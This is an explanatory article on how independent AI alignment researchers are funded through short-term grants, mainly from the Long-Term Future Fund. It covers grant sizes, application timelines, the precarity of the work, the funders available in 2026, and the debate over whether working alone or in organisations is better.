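# Independent alignment researchers on short-term grants

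## Who these researchers are and how they are paid

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems that may come to outperform their makers. Many alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a nonprofit laboratory, but independent researchers have no employer and choose their own agenda. They live on short-term grants, which usually cover six to twelve months of living and research costs, with no promise of renewal. For years those grants came most often from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of several donor-financed funds under EA Funds. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, named after a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, but its grant records still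 show in detail how independent researchers have made a living.

John Wentworth (2021), himself an independent researcher, explains in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that "independent" means self-employed: the researcher has to work out what to do, what to prioritize and how to be useful. It usually also means having no existing research agenda to follow, which Wentworth distinguishes from being technically self-employed but directed by a mentor. The LTFF funded both kinds of researcher. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists $45,000 for Max Kaufmann to spend nine months working with the researcher Owain Evans and others, as well as stipends for people pursuing entirely their own ideas. Neither kind of grantee is on a payroll, and the fund's totals don't separate them.

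Their backgrounds vary widely. Wentworth never went to graduate school. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, got his first grant in late 2019 and expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. A software engineer with three and a half years in industry writes in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* that their only machine-learning experience when they applied to the LTFF was half an online course. Other grantees were doctoral students, mathematicians changing fields, or people continuing a project from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers for about eight weeks.

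### From application to payment

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes some fictional but representative grants to show donors what their money might buy. In one, a highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, living somewhere cheap, receives a $55,000 stipend (the part of a grant that replaces a salary) to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail. The fund's managers thought they would fund a candidate this strong even if they had only $100,000 to give away in six months.

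Filling in the application takes much less time than the work that comes before it. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the application page from before the LTFF closed, said the form would take less than an hour, and Wentworth put his own applications at about a day each. He passes on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, of what usually got an alignment researcher funded: an application that showed a real grasp of the problem (which was rare), a reference from somebody the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same grasp. For a newcomer, that mostly means months of unpaid reading and posting. Wentworth guessed that a person with his background who knew what they wanted would need "a few months". Runway, the number of months a person can keep working on the money they have, therefore matters before the first grant as well as after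 it.

One fund manager then took charge of the application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could also score it. The fund made the grant if the average score cleared the funding bar, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years and was 2.9 in August 2023. Managers decided some cases by vote. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in the fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, that the managers leaned towards funding when one of them was very keen and the others were neutral.

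According to Bergal and colleagues, the manager usually set the amount by estimating what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live, and comparing their request with about 70 percent of that figure. The manager granted requests close to this benchmark and considered adjusting those far from it, but was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. By this method, a stipend of $55,000 would suit someone who could earn around $79,000 in industry. The managers wanted to pay enough that good people would not feel forced into industry, while discouraging those who mainly wanted money without supervision.

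Half of those who applied between January 2022 and April 2023 had an answer within 29 days. Approved applicants still had to wait for the money. In 2025, before a two-month pause in grantmaking, EA Funds reminded applicants that every recommendation depended on due diligence, the checks a charity makes before sending a payment. Grantees recommended by 1 June had to complete these checks by 10 June or wait until August. Anyone who applied on 10 May could expect to wait about twelve weeks for processing to begin. When the pause ended, EA Funds told individuals in its *Evaluation Process Update* to allow extra time because staff were handling registered charities first.

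Larger funders work in similar stages. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, aimed to answer applications within six weeks for some programmes and eight for others, with due diligence to follow. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5 percent of the grants it approves conditionally are eventually paid, and that most of the exceptions come at the grantee's request. Researchers with conditional approval there can therefore be nearly certain of getting the money but much less certain of when it will arrive, which matters when they have rent to pay.

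The public record of how these grants turn out is patchy. Zhang and colleagues describe results for a few highlighted grants, such as $1,500 for computing that helped Joshua Clymer produce a published paper and benchmark. For most of the others, the fund's lists give only a name (or "Anonymous"), a purpose and a sum.

When a grant ends, the researcher has to apply for another. By the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 report, Logan Smith, who worked on interpretability (the attempt to read what is going on inside a neural network), had received $40,000 from the fund every six months for two years. That is about $160,000 in all, but he could never count on more than six months of funding at a time. Alexander Turner's grants were less regular: $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, a $31,500 supplement to a university fellowship in 2022, a share of a $115,411 team grant in early 2023, and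 then $220,000 for a full year. When the fund published its report on that last grant, it had approved the money but not yet paid it. Two-year grants are rare on the fund's lists, but Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 towards two years of mathematical alignment work, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paying the other half of her stipend.

### How many people, and how much money

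The LTFF reported its grantmaking over windows that overlap, so the figures below cannot be added up from top to bottom.

| Period | Grants | Amount | Share of applications accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 paid | $12.16M paid | 37.4% | Bergal and colleagues |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 funded, from 878 applications | about $9.1M | 30% (by division) | Long-Term Future Fund |
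| May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 approved from 825 applications, 141 paid | $5.36M paid | 19.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

The first two rows cover nearly the same period but show different acceptance rates, perhaps because some of the 878 applications were still awaiting a decision. The fall to 19.3 percent in the last row is too big to explain that way. Average monthly applications had risen from 35 in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

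The LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35M in total, from its start in 2017 to August 2026, according to EA Funds. Going by the table, about half of that money went out in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024. LTFF-funded independent research was largely concentrated in those years.

The average grant between March 2022 and March 2023 was $34,600, but individual grants varied widely. The six-month stipends that Bergal and colleagues list include $6,000 for Iván Godoy, who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, $24,000 for Johannes Mayer and $40,000 for Jeremy Gillen. Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 for twelve months. Godoy's grant came to $1,000 a month, Dupuis's to $10,000 and Turner's last one to more than $18,000. Location explains part of the difference, since the managers started from local industry pay, and track record explains some of the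 rest.

These sums are small compared with the grants made by Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. In an informal tally of AI safety grants made in 2022, the LTFF's median grant was about $19,000 and Open Philanthropy's was about $239,000. The LTFF made 135 grants to Open Philanthropy's 53, but it spent around $5M, while Open Philanthropy spent over $70M. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45 percent of the LTFF's funding that year.

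Nobody seems to have published a count of independent alignment researchers for 2025 or 2026. Grant totals are a poor substitute because they include workshops, podcasts, doctoral support, biosecurity projects and new organisations. Some grants also paid several people at once, and the totals count people like Smith again every six months. They miss anyone living on savings or on another funder's money. The LTFF made 263 grants in its busiest reported twelve months, which suggests that it was supporting dozens, or perhaps the low hundreds, of independent alignment researchers at any one time. The data don't support a more precise estimate.

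### What a year on grants comes to

The graduate's $55,000 is a year's income only if the next grant begins the day the first one ends. Grantees often face a funding gap, the unpaid time between the end of one grant and the first payment of the next. Two months is a reasonable estimate, with one month for a decision at the median speed and another for due diligence and payment. A grantee who applies early enough may avoid the gap, but the wait may be longer for anyone whose application arrives during a pause like the one in 2025.

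If a two-month gap follows a twelve-month grant of $55,000, the money has to last fourteen months, which comes to $47,143 a year. If the fund pays at the same monthly rate but in six-month grants of $27,500, again with two months between them, each grant has to last eight months, and the yearly figure drops to $41,250. Renewing twice as often therefore costs the graduate almost $6,000 a year.

A self-employed person also pays for things that an employer would otherwise cover. If the graduate lives in the United States, these include health insurance and the employer's share of payroll taxes. Habryka's rule of thumb, in the report by Bergal and colleagues, is that self-employed pay should be 20 to 40 percent higher than a salary to make up for these expenses, administration and the like. Dividing each stipend by 1.2 and by 1.4 gives a range of roughly equivalent salaries, before income tax.

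| Pattern of grants | Stipend per calendar year | Equivalent US salary |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, no gap | $55,000 | $39,300 to $45,800 |
| Twelve months, then a two-month gap | $47,143 | $33,700 to $39,300 |
| Six months, then a two-month gap | $41,250 | $29,500 to $34,400 |

These figures are rough. Habryka was giving one manager's rule of thumb, and an itemised American budget would depend on the state, the grantee's age and family, and how the tax authorities treat the grant. The same stipend may go further outside the United States, where some grantees report paying no income tax on their stipends and many countries have public health insurance.

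Computing is the other large cost, and it varies with the research. A theorist may need only a laptop. The LTFF gave Clymer $1,500 for experiments on rented graphics processors and Andrei Alexandru $11,300 to fine-tune language models for an interpretability challenge. Both grants were for computing, so researchers did not always have to pay for it from a stipend. If the graduate does have to pay $1,500 a year, the six-month pattern leaves the equivalent of a salary between $28,400 and $33,100. A bill the size of Alexandru's would take about a fifth of the original $55,000.

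At any level of pay, a researcher with two-month gaps between grants loses a seventh of their annual income on twelve-month grants and a quarter on six-month grants. But people with better-paid alternatives got larger stipends, and a researcher on $120,000 can get through a two-month gap without much trouble.

### Five parts of precarity

People who call life on short-term grants precarious are complaining about more than low income. Precarity is how easily and how soon a person's income, legal standing and working conditions can end for reasons outside their control. A person's position can be precarious or secure at any level of pay. Five things can be measured separately for any researcher, whether or not they live on grants.

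- Length of commitment is the number of months of income that somebody has actually promised. For most independent researchers this is between six and twelve at the start of a grant, and it shrinks from there.

- Notice is the time between learning that the money will stop and its stopping. A grantee knows the last funded day from the outset but learns about renewal only when the next decision arrives. With a 29-day median, an application sent two months before the end of a grant gives about a month's notice of a refusal. An application sent in the final weeks may give none.

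- The number of possible payers is best counted by who decides and whose money it is, because the names on application forms can mislead. In 2021 Wentworth thought no other grantmaker as good a fit for this kind of work as the LTFF. A researcher who then turned to Open Philanthropy was asking the LTFF's own largest backer.

- Benefits and legal status cover whatever comes with the income. The LTFF provided no health insurance, office or operations support, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, acknowledged in the 2023 report that its stipends often offered less financial security than full-time employment.

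- What remains when the money ends may be savings, published work, a reputation or a route into a job. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the 2024 report, believed that Anthropic, the AI company, had gone on to hire some of the independent researchers whose interpretability work the LTFF had funded. A grantee whose project fails quietly may have much less to show.

### Funders open to individuals in late 2026

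Independent alignment researchers have more funders to choose from than they did in 2021, although some of the newer programmes are small and a few may have closed since the summer.

- The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026, accepts individuals at any time and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. It favours early-stage projects, so it is hard to say how somebody seeking a third or fourth renewal would fare.
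- Lightcone Commons, where several donors consider the same applications, can pay individuals and plans a round roughly every three months, as described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).
- The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is where some of the LTFF's former managers plan to go on making grants part-time. It is also one of the donors in Lightcone Commons.
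- Coefficient Giving takes individual applications on a rolling basis under *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, but mainly for training, events and media, and only secondarily for research itself.
- Manifund, a platform for quick grants, was helping in mid-2026 with payments for a new $1M round aimed at small AI safety projects.
- Leo Gao had by then made ten microgrants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work, and was looking for more unusual and ambitious ideas.
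- BlueDot's Rapid Grants come with Manifund's recommendation for speed.
- AISTOF, Jueyan Zhang's fund, has the same recommendation, though an applicant would need to ask whether it pays living costs.

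## The case for small grants to individuals

Defenders of these grants accept that most of them will achieve little. They argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance who will do good alignment research, so a funder should pay many people for a short time, look at what they produce and keep paying the few who do well. They expect those few to do enough good to make up for the rest. Large funders rarely make grants this small, so defenders also argue that somebody needs to specialise in them. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

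### Short grants as trials

Grantmakers have been frank about how little they could judge for themselves. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020), a report on one round of LTFF grants, includes Oliver Habryka's reasons for giving Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of alignment. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round, but he admitted that he didn't fully understand her research agenda and had relied mainly on what other researchers told him about it.

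John Wentworth once discussed grant applications with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated them. They disagreed about what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applicants very differently, but thought they would mostly agree on who should get any money at all. Wentworth said this was because there was enough money to fund ideas he thought were probably wrong but might plausibly be right. Funders can still make mistakes at that lower threshold. One researcher who replied to Wentworth's 2021 account had been blogging about alignment in his free time for about a year when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned him down. His application was then shared with other funders, and one of them offered him a grant a few months later.

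A hypothetical example shows why a funder in this position might prefer short grants. Suppose one of ten plausible candidates would do excellent work, but the fund can't tell which. A typical stipend is about $100,000 a year, according to Linchuan Zhang's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), so paying all ten for three years costs $3M. Paying all ten for six months costs $500,000, and keeping only the most promising one for another two and a half years adds $250,000. If six months is long enough to identify the right person, the fund gets the same three years of excellent research for $750,000, a quarter of the price. If it picks the right person only half the time, the cost per excellent researcher doubles to $1.5M, which is still less than $3M. The saving disappears if the fund is right only one time in four, and if it picks at random, the cost rises to $7.5M.

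The argument depends on how much a funder learns from six months of somebody's work. LTFF grantees sent in progress reports every six months. One fund manager expected to do most follow-up when a grantee reapplied, because a new decision would then depend on it. This makes sense for a trial, but it leaves the fund knowing much less about grantees who don't reapply.

Funders can also avoid some of the uncertainty. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 of the fund's early grants and found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. One reader of the longer, private version said few of the results surprised them. A fund could therefore save money by asking applicants to show what they can do before it pays them, as the LTFF in effect did with many newcomers. But then only people who can afford months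 of unpaid work get a trial.

Fund managers also gave trial grants disproportionately to people they already knew. In the comments on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former manager recalls that busy part-time managers relied heavily on their personal networks. Effective altruists and rationalists (a related community centred on the LessWrong forum) got money easily, while promising outsiders were much more likely to go unnoticed. If nobody can predict who will succeed, relying on personal networks is a bad way to choose grantees.

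Researchers also learn from a trial. The fund gave Lee Sharkey $44,668 to study ways of monitoring AI systems from the inside during the year before his doctorate. It paid another grantee for two months, and they spent a week or two on one open problem in each of several areas of alignment research. By the end they knew they wanted to continue, but a different funder rejected their application for the next stage, and they signed up to deliver food while they looked for another grant.

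### Who else would pay

Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, made the case for a specialist funder during a week when members of the Effective Altruism Forum were discussing where to donate. He was raising money, and said that a complete case would need cost-effectiveness estimates and comparisons with other uses of the money. He claimed that the LTFF did several things that no other organisation did together at a reasonable scale. It funded early-stage technical safety researchers outside the major laboratories, helped people move into work on existential risk, and provided money independent of the AI companies. It could also move quickly into new or odd areas that other funders might take six to 24 months to enter, if at all.

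According to Zhang, most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. That may overstate Open Philanthropy's minimum, since half of its AI safety grants in the 2022 tally were below about $239,000, but a $40,000 request from an individual was still well outside its usual range. Zhang also found that some funders accepted applications only at certain times, some wanted a long track record, and Manifund couldn't guarantee that anyone with money to give would read a particular proposal. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor in the area, because he knew less about it. A commenter thought that fund was less worried than the LTFF about bad publicity.

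Zhang estimated that $1M would pay for about ten person-years of work. Split evenly between newcomers and established researchers, it would support roughly five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers. Zhang called this the minimum viable scale. $1M pays for so little work because many of these people could earn $200,000 to $500,000 or more as software engineers. At the same rate, the nearly $35M that the LTFF gave away in its whole existence would pay for fewer than 350 person-years, even if all of it had gone to stipends.

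The independence Zhang described is harder to replace than the small grant size. AI companies employ many of the people who do technical safety research, and people who hope to work at one have a reason not to criticise it. Researchers with another source of income can speak more freely. Zhang thought many big funders were also compromised, or appeared to be, because their donors had invested in AI companies or their staff were close to the companies' leaders. This problem may get worse. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, it said other funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. A researcher funded by that money would have no employer but would still have some reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

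Zhang conceded that other organisations were already doing much of the work of helping people change careers. BlueDot ran introductory courses, MATS provided mentors, and employers had begun to hire people earlier. He thought trainees probably benefited a lot from having mentors and an organisation around them, and that being a grantee was often a poor experience. He expected the LTFF to fund fewer beginners and more people who were mid-career or already had some training. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort were applying to the fund.

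In Zhang's experience, proposed replacements for the LTFF had usually failed early or become narrower, and he doubted that this would change soon. Less than two years later the fund closed. As part of the background, its managers noted that other grantmakers now ran high-volume programmes in technical safety, career transitions, policy and training. The claim that nobody else will make these grants is therefore much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024. There are still few places where anybody can ask for a small sum at any time without an introduction, and the departing managers gave about $0.9M to the Transformative AI Fund partly to preserve that option.

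The new fund's founders make a somewhat different argument. They expect a great deal of philanthropic money to arrive and think the field has too few organisations able to spend it. They argue that every established organisation that receives a large grant first needed someone to fund its beginnings, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. They also think more people would try to found something if it didn't mean giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. Like the LTFF, they expect most of their grants to achieve little and an occasional one to achieve enough to justify the rest.

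This is a good argument for first grants to people who want to build organisations. It is a weaker argument for funding a mathematician who wants to work alone for ten years and needs a tenth grant as much as a first. The founders contrast the shortage of help for new organisations with the many existing fellowships, courses and grants for developing individuals. They accept applications from individuals, but they make small grants mainly because some recipients will grow into larger organisations.

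### The researcher's argument

Wentworth's case for independence starts from the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a science without a shared paradigm. Alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet, in unfinished technology, and they don't agree on how to describe it. Organisations tend to hire people to work on their existing agendas, but a self-employed researcher can start from a different description of the problem and bring in tools that other alignment researchers don't have. Wentworth's came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. The drawback is that independent researchers have to spend a lot of time explaining themselves, because readers and funders won't share their assumptions.

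He recommended this mainly for theoretical work, and to people with a broad technical background who like choosing their own direction. Critics reply that working alone harms many of those who try it. His argument is also weaker for researchers whose experiments need a supervisor, colleagues or a lot of computing, because they gain much less from having no employer.

Wentworth's terms in 2021 were very good: $90,000 a year, one-day applications, and an expected reply in about a month, from a fund that complained of having too few good projects to support. But the LTFF's acceptance rate roughly halved after April 2023. Until then, its median response time was still about a month, though Bergal put the average over the fund's whole history at 54 days and admitted that a few applicants had waited a very long time. The LTFF has now closed. A researcher could still ask the Transformative AI Fund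 for $90,000, but that fund is about two months old and won't publish a target for response times until it is confident of meeting it.

### Whether the successes pay for the failures

The closest thing to a test is Sempere's review of the grants that the LTFF made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five because of possible conflicts of interest and searched online for the results of the other 23, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

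| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unclear outcomes had also gone well, the figure would be 74 percent. The eleven clear successes received about 41 percent of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which he found a little disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

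That is respectable for speculative grants, but it doesn't show whether a few successes make up for the rest. Sempere compared each grant with what one might have expected of it, and a project can meet modest expectations without doing enough good to offset another's failure. Someone would still have to estimate how much good the best grants did. The sample also mixes researchers with people doing other work, such as running a community centre in Moscow. Sempere wasn't entirely an outsider either, since the LTFF had given him $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of independent research. The six unclear grants are also a problem for the cheap-trial argument. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online, he found that their work was unpublished or hard to find. Two years isn't always enough for an outsider to tell whether a grant worked, so six months may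 not be enough either.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, is one of the clearer successes. He received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views each. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 after allowing for Miles's other income, but pointed out that the views matter only if they lead to something, such as new researchers or donors. There is some evidence that they did, since one participant in a later discussion of the fund's record knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos.

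When Bergal stepped down as the LTFF's chair in 2023, she named seven recipients whose grants stood out as "great". Two were Miles and Kosoy. The others were Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company; AXRP, a podcast of interviews with researchers; a forecasting tournament on existential risk; David Krueger, a university academic; and the mentoring programme now called MATS. This is a decent record for a small fund, and MATS went on to train many of the fund's later applicants. But only Kosoy was plainly an independent alignment researcher, so the list is better evidence for small, early grants in general than for paying individuals to do research on their own.

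The failures include a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. *Review of past grants*, a complaint posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, pointed out that there was no sign of the game after almost two years. The manager who evaluated the grant replied that this was the default outcome for early projects of its kind, that money had been unusually abundant at the time, and that he probably wouldn't make the grant again. One commenter made the useful point that a funder betting on rare successes should expect research to lead nowhere quite often, but should at least get a game when it pays for one.

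The complaint also mentioned independent researchers who had published no papers. The fund held the grantees' progress reports and could have settled the matter by publishing what it knew. One of its managers said in the same discussion that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results, and suggested that finding a better way should be a priority for the following six months. No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed. A lack of money doesn't fully explain this, since another commenter estimated that 2 percent of the fund's spending, assuming $1M a year, would come to $60,000 over three years, enough to pay a competent outsider for four to six months of reviewing.

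Without a proper evaluation, defenders have tended to point to people who did well. Zhang suggests thinking of junior people in the field whom one respects and searching for their names together with "LTFF". This search will find successful people who had grants but miss grantees who achieved nothing, and it can't show which of the successful ones would have done just as well without the money. The fund's published highlights have a similar weakness. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, Zhang picked grants that seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work, such as $40,680 towards nine months of Gabriel Mukobi's university tuition. That's a reasonable way to show donors what their money buys, but it gives little evidence of how often the grants work.

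Sempere's approach of taking every grant in a given round solves part of this problem. Solving the rest would require comparing applicants who barely cleared the funding bar with those who barely missed it, since the two groups should have been about equally promising when they applied. The LTFF scored its applications and published anonymous descriptions of some that it narrowly rejected, so it had most of what such a study would need. The researcher whom the LTFF rejected and another funder then supported shows why the comparison matters, because he would count both as a failure of the LTFF's selection and as evidence that an LTFF grant wasn't essential.

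Even a good result would have given donors information only about the LTFF. Its managers closed the fund rather than pass on its name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It had evaluated the LTFF but won't rely on that evaluation when deciding whether to recommend the Transformative AI Fund.

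## The case that working alone is a trap

Some of the most serious criticism of independent research comes from people who approved grants for it. They accept that a few researchers do very well without an employer, but think many others would do better work with colleagues and a supervisor, and that some have little to show for a year or two alone.

### Drift, feedback and attention

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Daniel Eth recommended $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin, whose work included comparing biological evolution with deep learning as ways of producing intelligence. This was her third grant from the fund for independent research, and Eth thought it was time to consider the drawbacks of doing such work for years. He worried most about drift, where a researcher loses touch with the field's actual concerns and produces almost nothing of value. He also thought independent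 researchers got too little feedback on particular projects and on their skills. Even their good work could go unread, because they had no organisation or network to pass it around.

Eth saw no sign that McCaslin had drifted. He thought her questions were important and that many academics would have dismissed them as too speculative. But he believed her research had received less attention than it deserved, and he suggested that she post more unfinished work. That would also help against drift, since early feedback can lead a researcher to drop a bad question after a week when they might otherwise have spent the whole grant on it.

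Adam Gleave, another manager, applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. But in the same round he recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on alignment after a doctorate in distributed computing. Shimi already had research experience, and Evan Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi wanted to join an organisation but was struggling to find a position during the pandemic. Gleave was therefore funding a lightly supervised year on the way to a job, rather than a career spent working alone.

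The LTFF did little to replace a supervisor. In an appeal for donations to EA Funds that Zhang posted as Linch (2023), Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang admitted that they generally gave rejected applicants no feedback and gave promising grantees much less feedback than they would have liked. The fund had around five managers, most of them part-time, so it lacked the capacity to do more.

John Wentworth is the obvious counterexample. Four of the six managers gave his $35,000 grant in the 2021 round the highest possible score. Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, wanted researchers with Wentworth's record to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could work on ideas other people doubted. But although Wentworth had no employer, he had expert readers. Hubinger noted that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought highly of his work. Perhaps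 independent researchers mainly need a few people who understand their work and will criticise it, which a shared office or a weekly call might provide.

Independent work doesn't always drift, either. According to Zhang, some of Logan Smith's LTFF-funded research was quite similar to work that Anthropic later published to considerable excitement. This one well-chosen case shows that someone on six-month grants can stay close to what a leading lab finds useful, though not how often that happens.

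### How people get stuck

*Some advice on independent research* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) describes an apparent paradox. An organisation would like to hire somebody who can choose a good research question, carry out the work and notice their own mistakes, but anyone who can't yet do these things will probably do poor research alone. So it seems that almost nobody should be an independent researcher.

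Hobbhahn didn't think the paradox held in every case. He thought independent work could make sense for people whose ideas no organisation was pursuing, people who wanted to work part-time, doctoral students with a side project, or good candidates waiting for a post. He had enjoyed doing independent research alongside his own doctorate, but he worried about it becoming the standard answer whenever organisations had no room.

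Hobbhahn also sketched how a typical project might go. A newcomer gets a grant for a plausible idea, makes some progress and runs into obstacles. They cut the project down, find it still too ambitious, and cut it again. As the money runs out, they publish an unfinished piece of it, receive a few kind comments, feel dissatisfied and move on to something else. This was Hobbhahn's guess, and he offered no data on how many grants went this way.

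He sensibly recommends that before starting, researchers write two or three pages on the goal, the steps and how the work might help, and show them to someone more senior. He also advises them to look for collaborators, apply to training programmes, and commit to publishing a result even if nothing works. They should also decide whether they are trying to discover something or to learn. One reader of the post had tried original work too early, without the background to recognise what was new, and the disappointment put them off for a long time.

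Independent researchers have to organise all of this themselves, and those who most need a supervisor may be the worst at arranging a substitute. Employees and doctoral students get at least some of it by default. Doctoral students also finish with a certificate, whereas independent researchers, as Hobbhahn says, have to create their own evidence of competence.

Working alone can become a trap by making it harder to get hired. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Someone who has spent two years alone may have publications but is unlikely to have many such references. MATS has an interest in this finding, because its programme supplies that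 kind of reference.

Oliver Habryka, who recommended many of the LTFF's grants to individuals, thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, wasting their abilities and sometimes giving them a very bad time. But he said this while rejecting a claim that the LTFF was sceptical of funding independent researchers. He expected many excellent things to come out of independent research, and knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many people doing it. He thought a funder should consider each applicant carefully, since the same arrangement could suit one person and harm another.

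The person Habryka was arguing with replied that graduate school could waste talent too, and took five to ten times as long. Habryka was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, though he noted that many people leave a doctorate that doesn't suit them. They then discussed telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the unspent money, which Habryka thought the LTFF had done a few times. This is a good idea, but a grantee who stops early gives up their income, so it works best for people with savings or another job to go to.

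A reader of Wentworth's 2021 account of his career worried that his enthusiasm would persuade people to try independent alignment research when they couldn't afford the risk. The reader, who had once been attracted to an imagined version of that life, advised looking after one's own finances first and deciding in advance to look for another job if a certain period passed without a certain income. Another reader had avoided the risk by keeping an ordinary job in industry and doing alignment research as a hobby until they had a new source of income. That is much safer, but some jobs leave no time or energy for research.

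### Paying organisations instead

In their 2023 fundraising post, Parikh and Linch listed "inefficient usage of human capital" among the reasons not to donate to EA Funds. They wrote that the funds' small grants supported a whole community of people who lived by applying for them, some of whom might do more good in technology, policy or academia. They called the problem structural and didn't expect to solve it. But they addressed the warning to donors who already leaned toward this view, and they still thought the grants were worth making.

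Critics who want independent researchers to stay in AI safety would rather spend the money on organisations that can employ them. Hobbhahn made this case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after starting one himself, Apollo Research, and he warned readers that this made him biased. He now called independent research a "band-aid" on a much larger problem. He argued that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would accept the risk, and that women seemed less willing to than men, though he had only anecdotes for this. He also said that most people found working in a team more productive and enjoyable.

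Hobbhahn guessed that two to twenty times as many people could contribute to AI safety as existing organisations had room for. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the higher one was for those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no formal method and based the guess on what he had seen of hiring rounds and rejected applicants.

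Hobbhahn proposed that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, even if the groups were fairly junior. That would cover pay, computing, food, an office and equipment. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5M. At the LTFF's typical stipend of about $100,000 a year, the same money would support five to fifteen independent researchers. At the top of his range, each member of a team would have to achieve three times as much as an independent researcher to be equally good value. The real difference in cost is smaller, because a stipend often leaves out computing and an office.

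Hobbhahn thought funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because the staff would have learned useful skills and many of them could not otherwise have worked on AI safety. This argument is convincing if the money would otherwise go unspent, but less so if it comes out of grants to individuals, some of whom would have done good work.

The case for organisations gets stronger as donors have more to give. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it supported its claim that organisations are scarce by citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give away. Individual grants can't absorb nearly that much. Spending even $1 billion a year on grants of $100,000 would mean finding and assessing 10,000 independent researchers.

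Other funders were more cautious about new organisations in 2023. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants. She replied to Hobbhahn that new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often brought complications that academic research and career-transition grants did not. She set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to retrain. An LTFF manager guessed that even with twice as much money, the fund would rather support its existing grantees and additional independent researchers than most new organisations.

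### Too few posts

One machine-learning engineer who responded to Hobbhahn's post had managed a team in industry before spending about a year and a half on independent alignment research. A small LTFF grant helped him start. He talked regularly with employed researchers and went to conferences, but he was sick of working without colleagues. Many organisations had turned him down. He was applying for another grant without enthusiasm and thinking of taking a part-time job in ordinary machine learning just to have a team again. He later added that the post had led to a good position.

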